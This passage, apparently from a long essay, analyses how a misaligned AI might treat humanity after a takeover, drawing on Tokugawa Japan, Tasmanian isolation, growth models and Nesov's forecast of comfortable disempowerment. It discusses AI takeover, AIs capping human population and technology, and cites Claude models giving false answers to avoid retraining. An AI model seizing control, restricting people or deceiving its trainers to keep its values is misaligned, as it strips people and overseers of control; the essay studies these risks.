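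But the bonus would be tiny. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose, generously, that human output is worth as much to the AI as everything it could do with all the sunlight falling on Earth, and that the AI collects the rest of the Sun's light. In the worked example, w would be about two billion. At a discount rate of 1%, the AI would accept a yearly risk of roughly one in 700 billion in exchange for doubling human output, so almost any doubt about its guards would outweigh the extra tax.

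An AI in that position no longer has a reason to exploit people. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. But the AI also no longer has an economic reason to let human economies grow. It would not work people to exhaustion in zinc mines or build schools to make them better miners, and it would lose very little if they became poorer.

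Shulman told Soares that people could still be useful to an AI for science and trade, for instance if it wanted to know how evolved minds behave. That would give the AI a reason to keep a varied human society going, and perhaps to let that society develop naturally. The AI would not necessarily want the society to be large or advanced, since it could learn a lot from a small one and might prefer that the society's technology stay the same throughout the experiment.

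Human labour would be worth most just after a takeover, while the AI still lacked enough robots to run its mines, power stations and chip factories. It would then have a strong economic reason to keep people healthy, skilled and productive. But it would also be least secure then, and human growth would be most dangerous to it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that such a ruler would encourage work that posed no threat and block the rest. As robots took over the work, the economic reason to treat people well would fade. People could then lose freedoms that had depended on their usefulness, unless the AI had become secure enough to tolerate those freedoms or cared about people for other reasons.

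## Centuries of restriction in Japan and isolation in Tasmania

Most of the Allied limits on Germany and Japan ended within ten years, too soon to show how limits affect a society over many generations. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, restricted their subjects' travel, ships, books and weapons for more than two centuries, partly to stop anyone from growing strong enough to challenge them. Rising seas, rather than anyone's decision, separated Tasmania's few thousand people from the rest of humanity for about ten thousand years.

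### The Tokugawa restrictions

Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of Japan in 1600 after more than a century of civil war. Many of the regional lords who had fought against him kept land and soldiers. His family feared that these lords would buy European guns and that Japanese Catholics would side with foreign missionaries against the government.

*Regulating Foreign Relations* (Vaporis, 2012) prints Japan's main orders in English. From 1605, nobody could build a ship that carried more than 500 koku (about 75 tonnes) of rice, which ruled out ocean-going vessels. In 1635, the shogunate banned Japanese ships from sailing to foreign countries and set the death penalty for anyone who secretly went abroad or came home after living there. In 1639, it told officials to destroy any Portuguese ship that came and behead everyone aboard. Envoys from Macau came the next year to ask for a change of policy, and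 officials executed 61 of them.

Enforcement relied heavily on informers. In 1635 the reward for exposing a high-ranking priest was 100 pieces of silver. By 1636 it was 200 or 300, according to the translation in the University of Pittsburgh's *Sakoku Edict*. Officials searched incoming ships and, according to an EBSCO reference article, tortured Christians to make them give up their faith or betray others. Families also had to get a Buddhist temple to certify that they were not Christian.

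To control the lords, the shogunate made them spend alternate years in its capital, Edo (now Tokyo), and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The journeys and the cost of a second household used up money the lords might have spent on armies.

The limits on books were narrower. In 1630 the shogunate banned Chinese-language works by Jesuit missionaries, including some on mathematics and astronomy, and inspectors in Nagasaki checked imported books for Christian content. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune, who wanted a more accurate calendar, relaxed the ban for books that did not promote Christianity. Japanese doctors later taught themselves Dutch, and in 1774 a group of them published a translation of a European anatomy textbook. Yoshimune relaxed the ban because he wanted knowledge that foreigners had, and an AI that knew far more than its subjects would not have that reason to relax its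 limits on them.

### How closed Japan was

Older histories call Tokugawa Japan a "closed country", or *sakoku*. In a profile of the historian Ronald Toby, Shimizu (2025) credits Toby's 1984 book *State and Diplomacy in Early Modern Japan* with challenging this view. The historian Wigen quotes Toby's conclusion that Japan remained part of East Asia in diplomacy, scholarship and trade.

The details in Vaporis support Toby. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese only after the Dutch promised to make up the lost trade. It then confined the Dutch to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, but trade with China and Korea grew. Foreign trade fell only in the early eighteenth century, when officials worried that Japan was losing too much silver and copper. They encouraged people to produce silk and ginseng in Japan instead.

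The Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450-1770* says that Korea and China had always mattered more to Japan than Europe did. Arano, in *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan*, credits the shogunate's managed system of trade and diplomacy with preserving peace, prosperity and independence. *A History of Japan, 1582–1941*, however, says that some historians have exaggerated the trade with Korea through the island of Tsushima.

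Historians have good reason to stop calling Japan "closed" for the state and its licensed merchants, but the word is still fairly accurate for nearly everyone else, since ordinary people could not legally leave.

### Peace, population and income

After the shogunate crushed a largely Christian uprising in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries. Trade restrictions probably helped by keeping foreign weapons from the lords, but the Tokugawa victory and the hostage system may have mattered more.

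Japan's population rose from roughly 17 million in 1600 to about 31 million in 1721, then stayed near 30 million until the mid-1800s. The shogunate set no cap on population, but famine kept numbers down, especially in the 1780s and 1830s, and some families limited their size by abortion or infanticide. *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) reports that the population fell slightly between 1721 and 1804. Cold weather and a weak economy hit the east, while the west kept growing. Famines had become less frequent than in medieval times, but without ocean-going ships Japan could not easily import food when harvests failed.

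Bassino and colleagues estimate that income per person barely rose between 1600 and 1721. They still count this as a success, because earlier periods of rapid population growth had made people poorer. After 1721 income per person rose, and manufacturing grew fastest, much of it in villages. Some of this growth came after 1846, probably with help from renewed foreign trade. Over the long run Japan gained on China and India but fell further behind north-western Europe. The figures are uncertain because they depend on scattered records of wages, harvests and town sizes, but they are evidence against stagnation.

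Edo had about a million people in the eighteenth century and was among the largest cities in the world. Its residents supported kabuki theatre, a large publishing trade and the colour woodblock prints that later influenced European painters. By a common estimate, about 40–50% of boys and 15% of girls were getting some schooling by 1868, though the rates varied a lot between regions.

Original research continued too. The mathematician Seki Takakazu was working with determinants in 1683, about as early as anyone in Europe. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia, about four decades before American surgeons began using ether. He swore his pupils to secrecy, and doctors in other countries did not learn the method, an example of how isolation can harm outsiders as well as the people inside.

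### Guns in the villages

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) is the best-known account of Japan as a society that gave up a technology. It argues that the Japanese went back to the sword and hardly used firearms for over 200 years. According to *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, Perrin concluded from this that people can control technology after inventing it, and that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". The reviewer doubted that one odd case from a peaceful feudal society could prove the first conclusion.

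Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, shows that Japanese historians reject Perrin's story that Japan gave up the gun. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. In 1745, the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns for hunting, and by 1836 they had 586. Farmers mostly used guns to shoot or scare off the boar and deer that ate their crops. Perrin's economic lesson also looks doubtful, because the economy did grow, though slowly.

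Perrin's account is partly true. The shogunate controlled the main gunmaking towns, and production fell. Gunsmiths in Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year around 1700. In 1850, most Japanese guns were still matchlocks much like those of the 1500s, fired by touching a burning cord to the powder. European armies had moved on to better designs. Peace had removed most of the reason to improve weapons, so it is hard to say how much of this lag the restrictions caused.

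The shogunate stayed in power even though there were perhaps 150,000 or more guns in the country, because it could usually stop anyone from organising an army to use them. An AI with good policing might similarly let people keep many tools that would be dangerous if an organised group used them.

### The American warships

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steam-powered, into the bay below Edo and demanded that Japan open relations. The Dutch had told the shogunate that the Americans were coming, and its officials knew that Britain had recently defeated China. But Japan had no navy that could stop Perry. It signed a treaty in 1854 and, in 1858, a full commercial treaty that kept Japanese tariffs low and exempted Americans from Japanese courts. Anger at these concessions helped bring down the shogunate in 1868.

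The first Tokugawa rulers made rules against particular enemies and, as Vaporis points out, did not intend to isolate the country. By the time the Americans arrived two centuries later, Japanese officials were defending the resulting isolation as "ancestral law". People living under an AI's limits might also come to defend them, even after the original danger had passed.

In 1853 Japan was weak relative to other countries, which had advanced much faster, but its people were richer than their ancestors had been. Japan had only about 3% of the world's population, so most inventors lived elsewhere. After 1868 the Japanese could hire foreign engineers, buy foreign machines and study at foreign universities, and in 1905 they defeated the Russian navy.

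If an AI capped the growth and technology of all humanity, no freer human society would overtake the rest and threaten it. But if the AI ever lifted the cap, people would have no such society to learn from and would have to make the discoveries they had missed themselves, unless the AI shared its own.

### What Tasmanians stopped making

People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and flooded the route. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people, with the simplest set of tools that Europeans recorded anywhere.

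Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, estimates that the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, including one-piece spears, throwing clubs and stone tools. Aboriginal Australians across Bass Strait had most of these and hundreds more, among them boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

Excavations suggest that Tasmanians lost some skills their ancestors had. Their ancestors made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Some had probably been used to sew warm clothes. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore loose wallaby skins and greased their bodies against the cold.

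Fish bones also disappeared, about 3,800 years ago. Fish had earlier supplied around a fifth of the meat people ate, yet the Tasmanians later refused the fish that European sailors offered them. Other skills improved over the same period. Stone tools became finer, and Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago.

### Henrich's model

Henrich argues that the island had too few people to maintain its most difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. A larger group is more likely to include someone who does better.

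Let N be the number of learners. Let a be how far the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill, and let b measure how much the results vary. Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a curve with a long tail of unusually good copies. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from choosing the best of N people, and it grows with the logarithm of N. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(a/b − 0.577). A skill that is hard to copy has a large a relative to b, so it needs more learners to improve.

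Henrich estimates that Tasmania's 4,000 people included about 800 learners for a typical skill, after leaving out children, older people and the sex that did not practise it. The table compares this with a pool of 4,000 learners, roughly what Tasmanians might have had if they had stayed in contact with mainland groups.

| Difficulty (a/b) | Learners needed | With 4,000 learners | With 800 learners |
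|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | Improves | Improves |
| 7 | 616 | Improves | Improves |
| 8 | 1,674 | Improves | Declines |
| 9 | 4,551 | Declines | Declines |

Isolation could therefore have made harder skills decline while simpler ones kept improving, which fits the finer stone tools and the missing bone tools. The result still holds if people learn partly from their parents rather than only from the best. Skills then change more slowly, but the number of learners needed stays the same.

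An AI that held humanity at 8 million people would leave far more learners than any of these thresholds. But the relevant number is how many people learn each skill, and a society of that size might have only a handful of specialists in each of many branches of modern engineering. Writing and video would lower a by making copying more accurate.

### The case against the model

Some archaeologists argue that Tasmanians gave things up because they had better options. Grease may have protected people from rain and wind better than clothes did, and seals and seabirds may have been more worthwhile than fish. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where the climate was similar or harsher. People there also hunted seals and used grease, but they kept fishing nets, sewn clothing, barbed spears, and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. Climate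 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could still explain one or two of the losses.

The fishing evidence is less secure. One archaeologist has suggested that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich answers that fish bones disappear from later layers even though seal bones continue. He adds that his argument does not depend on the islanders having once fished, because it would be almost as puzzling if people on such a coast had never done so.

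Other critics object to the mathematics. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, points out that Henrich's model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies and how carefully people choose whom to copy. For example, if each person knows only ten possible teachers, the population size that matters may be closer to ten than to 800. If there is a limit to how good a lucky copy can be, adding learners soon stops helping. Vaesen found that the model mostly holds under weaker assumptions, but later critics concluded that there is little evidence that population size explains changes in ancient technology.

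Comparisons between living or recent societies give mixed results. The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger Pacific island populations had more kinds of fishing tools. Among continental hunter-gatherers, climate seems to predict toolkits better than population size does. Henrich's mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured a and b for the skills that Tasmanians lost, so his model shows only how the losses could have happened.

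Tasmanians lived on the island for ten thousand years after the sea rose, longer than any state has existed, so the losses don't mean they were failing either.

### What colonisation did

British colonists settled in Tasmania in 1803. They took Aboriginal hunting grounds for sheep, kidnapped women and children, and brought new diseases. In the Black War of the 1820s and early 1830s, colonists killed at least several hundred Aboriginal people, and Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists. The government then moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Officials later falsely claimed that Aboriginal Tasmanians were extinct. In 2021 about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Many are descended from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

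The missing tools probably made little difference to this outcome. Aboriginal people on the mainland had spear-throwers, nets and hundreds of other tools, and they too lost their land and much of their population. Boomerangs and warmer clothes would not have made up for the colonists' guns, numbers and diseases.

### Restriction, isolation and small numbers

The Japanese and Tasmanian cases differ in too many ways to compare directly. Adding mainland Australia and Tierra del Fuego helps separate the possible causes.

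| Society | Rulers restricted technology | Contact with outsiders | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1721–1846 | Yes | Limited but continuous | About 30 million | Slow growth, outdated weapons |
| Mainland Australia before 1788 | No | Very little | At least 200,000 | Hundreds of specialised tools |
| Tierra del Fuego | No | Regular | At least twice Tasmania's | Nets, bows and sewn canoes |
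| Tasmania | No | None | About 4,000 | Some complex tools lost |

Mainland Australians were isolated from most of humanity but kept complex tools. The people of Tierra del Fuego were few but also kept complex tools, and they learned from their neighbours. If Henrich is right, small numbers and isolation together caused the damage in Tasmania. Four cases cannot prove this, since the societies also differed in climate, food and history.

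Japan had neither problem to the same degree. A ban on advanced chips that left billions of people in contact with one another would resemble Japan's situation more than Tasmania's. If an AI kept only a few thousand people as a sample of the species, their situation would be closer to that of the Tasmanians, especially if the AI shared none of its knowledge with them.

### Population and new ideas

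Even a society that never loses a skill may learn more slowly if its population stops growing. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, observes that inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of a useful idea, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can share them. In his simplest model, the growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.

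As evidence, Kremer compares regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World had by far the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If population had nothing to do with technology, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of this order. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

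This evidence is suggestive but weak, because it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in crops, animals and dates of settlement. Kremer also repeats a claim that Tasmanians could not make fire, which later researchers have disputed. He thinks lost skills matter little at the scale of the whole world.

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022), the economist Charles Jones uses a more general equation, in which ideas can become harder to find as knowledge accumulates:

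growth rate of A = α × N^λ / A^β.

Here A is the stock of knowledge and N is the number of people. The constant α measures how productive people are at research, and λ measures how much adding people increases research output. New ideas become harder to find more quickly when β is larger. If β is zero, a fixed population produces steady growth forever. Studies of research in particular fields suggest that β is about 3 when λ is 1.

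Suppose the population stays fixed at 8 billion and knowledge is growing at 1% a year today. With Jones's values, the equation gives A = A₀(1 + 0.03t)^(1/3) after t years, where A₀ is today's knowledge. The last column assumes instead that an AI cuts the population to 8 million at the start and holds it there, and that no existing knowledge is lost.

| Years from now | Knowledge with 8 billion people (today = 1) | Yearly growth with 8 billion | Knowledge with 8 million people |
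|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 0.25% | 1.001 |
| 300 | 2.15 | 0.10% | 1.003 |
| 1,000 | 3.14 | 0.03% | 1.01 |

Knowledge takes about 230 years to double with 8 billion people, and almost 1,900 more to double again. The first doubling takes over 230,000 years with 8 million people. A population cap could therefore lead to near stagnation, though it would do little to stop people from building a rival AI.

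Some of the slowdown at 8 billion people would happen even without a cap. In this model, keeping growth at 1% a year requires the population to grow by 3% a year, which is impossible for long on one planet. Societies have partly avoided this limit by employing a larger share of people as researchers, but that share cannot rise forever either.

According to Jones, growth slows but never stops if the population stays fixed. If the population falls by 1% a year, knowledge approaches a ceiling about 60% above today's level. A population cap that kept tightening would therefore limit knowledge more in the long run than one that stayed at 8 billion.

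Japan's population hardly changed between 1721 and 1846, but its income per person rose. This is consistent with Jones's prediction for a fixed population, though some of the new ideas came from abroad, and income can also rise through better use of old ideas.

### What an AI's tools would change

All these calculations assume that people do the research with tools no better than today's. The For Our Posterity blog post *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* mentions Jones's suggestion that AI could assist or replace human researchers.

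In Jones's equation, tools that make each person ten times as productive at research have the same effect as ten times as many people. With such tools, 8 billion people would raise knowledge to 6.7 times today's level in a thousand years, compared with 3.1 times without them. Tools that made people a thousand times as productive would let 8 million people learn as quickly as 8 billion do without them. But growth would still slow unless the tools kept improving.

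Tools that powerful might do most of the research by themselves. Human population size would then matter much less than how much the AI was willing to share. The AI could double people's knowledge in an afternoon by giving them a library, saving them more than two centuries of work, but it might leave out anything that could help them build a rival.

AI teachers could also help a small population keep its skills. In Henrich's model, a teacher that cut a skill's difficulty from 9 to 5 by making it easier to copy would reduce the number of learners needed from about 4,600 to 83. But if the AI did the work itself, people might stop practising, and some skills could disappear even in a population of billions. People could live comfortably while the AI supplied them, but they might not know how to make what they needed if it stopped.

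## Nesov's forecast of a comfortable humanity without power

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, expects something like a comfortable life for humanity, supplied by an AI. In his 2025 post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he predicts that if AI companies stay on their present course, people will probably survive and live very well, but on a tiny share of the universe's resources that never grows. In the comments, he put the chance of extinction at about 20% and the chance that humans get a significant part of the reachable universe at about 2%. He gave perhaps 1% to futures that warp human life in ways people would reject on reflection, which leaves about 77% for futures in which people live comfortably but have no power.

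### From slight care to a good life

Nesov assumes that the AIs care slightly about people. He thinks that if humans discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, they would not want it to die out or suffer, provided that protecting it took almost no resources and was completely safe. AIs may end up with about this much concern for humans, because developers train them on human writing and then try, with some success, to give them good values.

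He also assumes that the AIs eventually gain an overwhelming lead, after which they have nothing to fear from people and no use for their labour. Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because they want something from them, and the suffering is a side effect of getting it cheaply. An AI that wanted nothing from people would have no such reason to treat them badly.

With that lead, the AIs could prevent people from doing harm, and look after them, using very few resources. Supporting humans takes matter and compute, but knowledge can be shared with them without being used up. A cure for ageing, for example, may take a great deal of research to find but almost no effort to copy. Once an AI has set some resources aside for humans, Nesov sees no reason why it wouldn't make their lives as good as those resources allow. That could include leaving them problems to solve for themselves, if their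 lives would feel empty without them.

Even a billionth of the Sun's output is about 4 × 10¹⁷ watts, some 20,000 times humanity's current energy use. Divided among eight billion people, that is 48 megawatts each. People could not use that much on the Earth's surface without overheating it, but they could use it in space or as digital minds.

Nesov therefore expects humanity to have tightly limited resources but almost no limit on its knowledge or technology. An AI concerned about its own security would have a reason to limit those too. Nesov avoids this conflict by suggesting that humans might be harmless if they lived in a virtual world, without direct access to the physical one. They could study AI there and even build one, which would run on humanity's own share of compute and could not affect anything outside. Nobody would have to alter people's minds to stop them from thinking about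 rebellion. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, by contrast, has to sabotage AI research because its humans have real laboratories.

The idea is clever, but it replaces one restriction with another. People who could invent whatever they liked would depend on the AI for everything physical, including the hardware they ran on. It also works only for digital people or something close to them. If humans stay on Earth with their own factories, the AI still has to choose among guards, locked chips and bans, and an AI that cares only slightly about humans might not choose the mildest.

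Nesov also has a broad idea of survival, since he uses "the future of humanity" to mean all the later minds and developments that grow out of today's civilisation, which might include few or no biological humans. He accepts that a stingy AI could let everyone now alive die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs acting as its first society. His 20% for extinction is therefore not comparable with Greenblatt's 25%, which counts any takeover that leads to the death of every human.

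### The loss that remains

Nesov thinks people on a fixed share can never grow to the level of the strongest AIs, however kind the AI is. A given amount of matter can do only so much computation, and a mind that spreads out to use more matter is slowed by the distance between its parts. Light takes over four years to reach the nearest star, so if a mind were split between there and here, each half would wait more than eight years for a reply from the other. The matter around one star is therefore about the most that a quick-thinking mind can use. A person with 48 megawatts would have over two million times the power of a human brain, but an AI with a whole star would have eight billion billion times as much power as that person.

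The share also limits how long humanity can last. After the stars have burned out, a civilisation with a small store of energy will have to shrink or stop sooner than one with a large store. An AI can solve most other human problems by sharing knowledge, which it can do without losing anything, but to solve this one it would have to give up matter, which is scarce even for a superintelligence.

Nesov concludes that people are giving up an enormous amount by hurrying. About four billion galaxies are within reach, and the expansion of the universe puts another one out of reach every few years. Humanity would lose a few hundred galaxies, or less than a ten-millionth of the total, if it waited a thousand years before building a superintelligence, but it may lose nearly all of them if it builds a rival species now.

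### Objections in the comments

One commenter called the forecast a "very fragile equilibrium". If the AI valued humans slightly less, it would use their resources for something else, and humans would die out, quickly or slowly. If it valued them slightly more, it would share real power with them.

The middle ground is wider than this suggests. Suppose that keeping people comfortable takes a billionth of the AI's resources and that real power begins at one percent. Any level of concern between those two would leave people comfortable but without power, and the top of that range is ten million times the bottom. The objection is stronger if the concern can fade. If it halved every century, even an AI that started at the top of the range would fall below the bottom after about 2,300 years.

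Another commenter worried that in the early years an impatient AI might turn the biosphere into computing hardware before its slight concern for humans made any difference. Nesov agreed that the wish to preserve humanity has to form while there is still something to preserve. He suggested that digitising everyone and rebuilding them later might take the fewest resources. That would protect humanity as he defines it, but many people would not consider it survival.

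In a further objection, a commenter took up Yudkowsky's comparison between sparing the Earth and asking a billionaire for a few dollars. The commenter admitted that the billionaire Jeff Bezos did raise the Apollo 11 rocket engines from the sea floor and give them to the Smithsonian, but argued that the public didn't choose that gift. Humans wouldn't choose what an AI gave them either ("we don't get to choose what existence means"), and it might be storage space for their brain scans.

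A commenter asked whether a superintelligence might care as little about humanity as a billionaire does about one stranger. Nesov replied that no billionaire can afford every good cause, whereas humanity as a whole is a single conspicuous cause that AIs could support with a small share of their resources. He granted that the argument fails unless the AIs care to begin with, and that the small share required helps only up to a point. He said his description of human existence concerned what happens within the resources that an AI has already set aside for humans.

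That last reply doesn't answer the objection, because an AI could set resources aside for humans without wanting them to be happy, just as a museum preserves rocket engines without letting them fly. Nesov's forecast requires an AI that cares how people's lives go by their own standards. His octopus example assumes this kind of concern, since the humans in it don't want the octopuses treated badly. Training on human writing gives some reason to expect such an attitude, but the commenter pointed to the fate of indigenous peoples and extinct species as evidence of how humans treat those in their power. Someone else answered that people do spend a little on endangered species, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would keep humanity alive. That is true, but conservationists rarely consider how the animals would prefer to live, so the comparison supports survival more than it supports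 a life people would choose.

Nesov also has to explain how slight care for humans would carry over from the first powerful AIs to much stronger ones. He thinks the early AIs might see the danger of creating a smarter AI with different goals, and enforce a long halt on building one until they could do it safely. Their successors would then inherit whatever care they had. A commenter thought this unlikely, since an AI might have no attachment to its present values and would press ahead. The judging experiment by Lynch and colleagues is modest evidence for Nesov, because some Claude models gave false answers when true ones would have trained ethical refusals out of later models.

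### Surviving a thousand years

If the forecast is right, humans under such an AI might last longer than they would have by themselves. Very little of the gain would come from protection against nature. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how large the natural risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

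e^(−μt).

At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, they would have had a one-in-ten chance, so the true risk is probably below that too. If we count the whole genus *Homo*, which has lasted about two million years, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000. The table gives the chance of survival at each limit.

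| Yearly natural risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 93% | 49% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 98.9% | 89% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so its record may reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of this survivorship bias with models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. In the simplest model, allowing for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction had been very likely, the few species that became capable of science in time would mostly have done so quickly, and would have a short history. The bias becomes severe only if reaching science always takes about the same very long time, which they consider implausible.

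Over a thousand years, an AI that stopped every asteroid and volcano would raise the chance of human survival by at most seven percentage points, and probably by about one. These figures assume that people are no more vulnerable than their ancestors were. A few thousand people in a single reserve could be much more vulnerable, as the people of Flinders Island may have been. If an AI imposed a very low population cap, it would have to protect people from a danger that the cap had increased.

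Human-made dangers are larger, and a record from the Stone Age can't be used to estimate them. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the three researchers, guessed in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that natural risks have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, and engineered pandemics 1 in 30. If the pandemic figure stayed the same for ten centuries, humanity would have about a 71% chance of avoiding a catastrophe of that kind throughout. An AI that wanted people alive could remove most of this risk by watching every biological laboratory.

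Nesov doubts that humanity needs an AI to control dangerous inventions. He argues that a world able to hold back superintelligence for a thousand years could probably control its other dangerous inventions too. Holding it back that long would be encouraging evidence, but a biological laboratory is much easier to hide than a data centre full of advanced chips.

### Depending on one guardian

This protection would leave people dependent on an AI that might stop caring about them. If the chance of that were 1 in 1,000 each year, there would be a 37% chance that the AI still cared about them after a thousand years. At 1 in 10,000 each year, there would be a 90% chance. The AI would be less dangerous than the engineered pandemics in Ord's estimate only if the yearly chance that it would stop caring were below about 1 in 3,000.

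Nesov thinks that even a minimal concern for humans would last indefinitely if the AIs are competent and coordinated enough to stop their values from drifting. No human government has kept the same aims for 3,000 years, but an AI can copy itself exactly, and almost any goal gives it a reason to keep that goal. The reason is weaker for a minor goal, but even a billionth of the effort of a civilisation spread over many galaxies would be enough for a lot of checking that the goal hadn't changed.

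The AI could also keep the same goal but change its mind about what satisfies it. Soares suggested that an AI that cared about something resembling humans might replace humans with an improved version. It could do this even after treating people well for five centuries.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* makes nearly the opposite forecast. It predicts that people will voluntarily hand over more and more power, even if developers learn to make each AI serve its user, until AIs control the future and an ever larger share of real resources. Humans would then be unlikely to survive for long. The disagreement may depend largely on whether AIs can restrain one another. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that AIs content with little would lose ground to greedier ones unless the AIs coordinated, and AIs under that competitive pressure might be unable to show humans any kindness.

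A guardian that meant well could still fail. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines the memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one, they spear anteaters faithfully but never study disease, and the colonies die of an infection. In another, they identify the fungus that causes the infection but may take only actions that ants can recognise, such as leading a sick ant away, which rules out an antifungal drug. In a third, they breed anteaters and release them next to the colonies because they enjoy killing the anteaters.

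Conitzer is writing about AIs that people have tried to align, so those AIs at least have instructions to help humans. A misaligned AI with a slight concern for people would have picked it up by accident, and its idea of helping could be narrower or stranger. If the AI failed, people would have nobody else to turn to. A society that had run its own power stations and hospitals could hope to recover from many disasters, but people living as software on the AI's computers would die when the computers stopped.

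### Comfort as a catastrophe

Even if people lived safely and well for millions of years, some philosophers would put the outcome in the same category as extinction. Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. One of his examples is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Technological maturity means close to the greatest control over nature that anyone could achieve. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If that potential is far above the present level, locking in the present would qualify. Ord compares this to parents never educating their child, who may not suffer at the time but loses much of what life could have offered.

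Life under the Gatekeeper might count as stagnation in Bostrom's sense if people never got past what near-human machines can discover. Nesov's humans would have mature technology, so they would fall under Bostrom's "flawed realisation", in which a civilisation reaches maturity in a way that is badly and permanently flawed. The distinction matters less for Ord, since humanity has lost nearly all its potential in both worlds.

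Whether a future in which people live comfortably could still be a catastrophe depends heavily on how value grows with resources. If extinction is worth 0, the best use of everything within reach is worth 1, and value rises in proportion to resources, then a happy humanity with a billionth of the resources is worth a billionth. An AI that gave people wonderful lives would have avoided almost none of the loss. Someone who thinks the first ten billion good lives matter far more than the next ten billion would conclude that the AI had avoided much more of it.

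How bad a takeover would be also depends on what would have happened without it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define an existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. If humanity had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the galaxies well, a takeover would destroy almost all of its potential but would lower the expected value of the future by only about a thousandth of the maximum. The loss would be smaller still if the AI's own civilisation had some value. Bostrom's definition allows for this because it covers intelligent life from Earth, not only humans. But a misaligned AI could just as easily fill the galaxies with things of no value.

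### People alive now

*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes discussing extinction and stagnation separately. Extinction and the collapse of civilisation seem bad on many more moral theories than lasting stagnation does. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended one such theory, on which morality requires making people happy but not creating more happy people. On this view, failing to create the trillions who might have lived around other stars would wrong nobody. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but a comfortable humanity confined to one solar system might have little to regret.

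This answers much, but not all, of Bostrom's and Ord's case. If an AI's medicine kept today's people alive for millions of years, some of them would probably want to explore, or to enlarge their minds beyond what their share allowed. They would lose that chance themselves, whether or not people who never exist matter morally. A population cap would also affect people now living, by stopping some of them from having children.

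*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that disempowerment might make little practical difference to most people, because almost every individual already lives without power over the direction of civilisation. It accepts that disempowerment would be very bad for humanity as a whole. The argument is persuasive about daily life, and the people of Tokugawa Edo built a rich culture under rulers they had no say in choosing. But it is less convincing when rulers behave badly. Although one person can do almost nothing about a government, millions together can strike, vote it out or overthrow it, and they could not do this under a superintelligence.

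People may also value control for its own sake. They save money, study and look after their health partly to have more say over their own lives. A future that permanently prevented them from gaining more control would deny many of them something they want, even if it met all their other needs.

### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains why kindness might not be enough. One party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. The stronger party need not actually interfere, so a slave whose owner never gives an order is still dominated.

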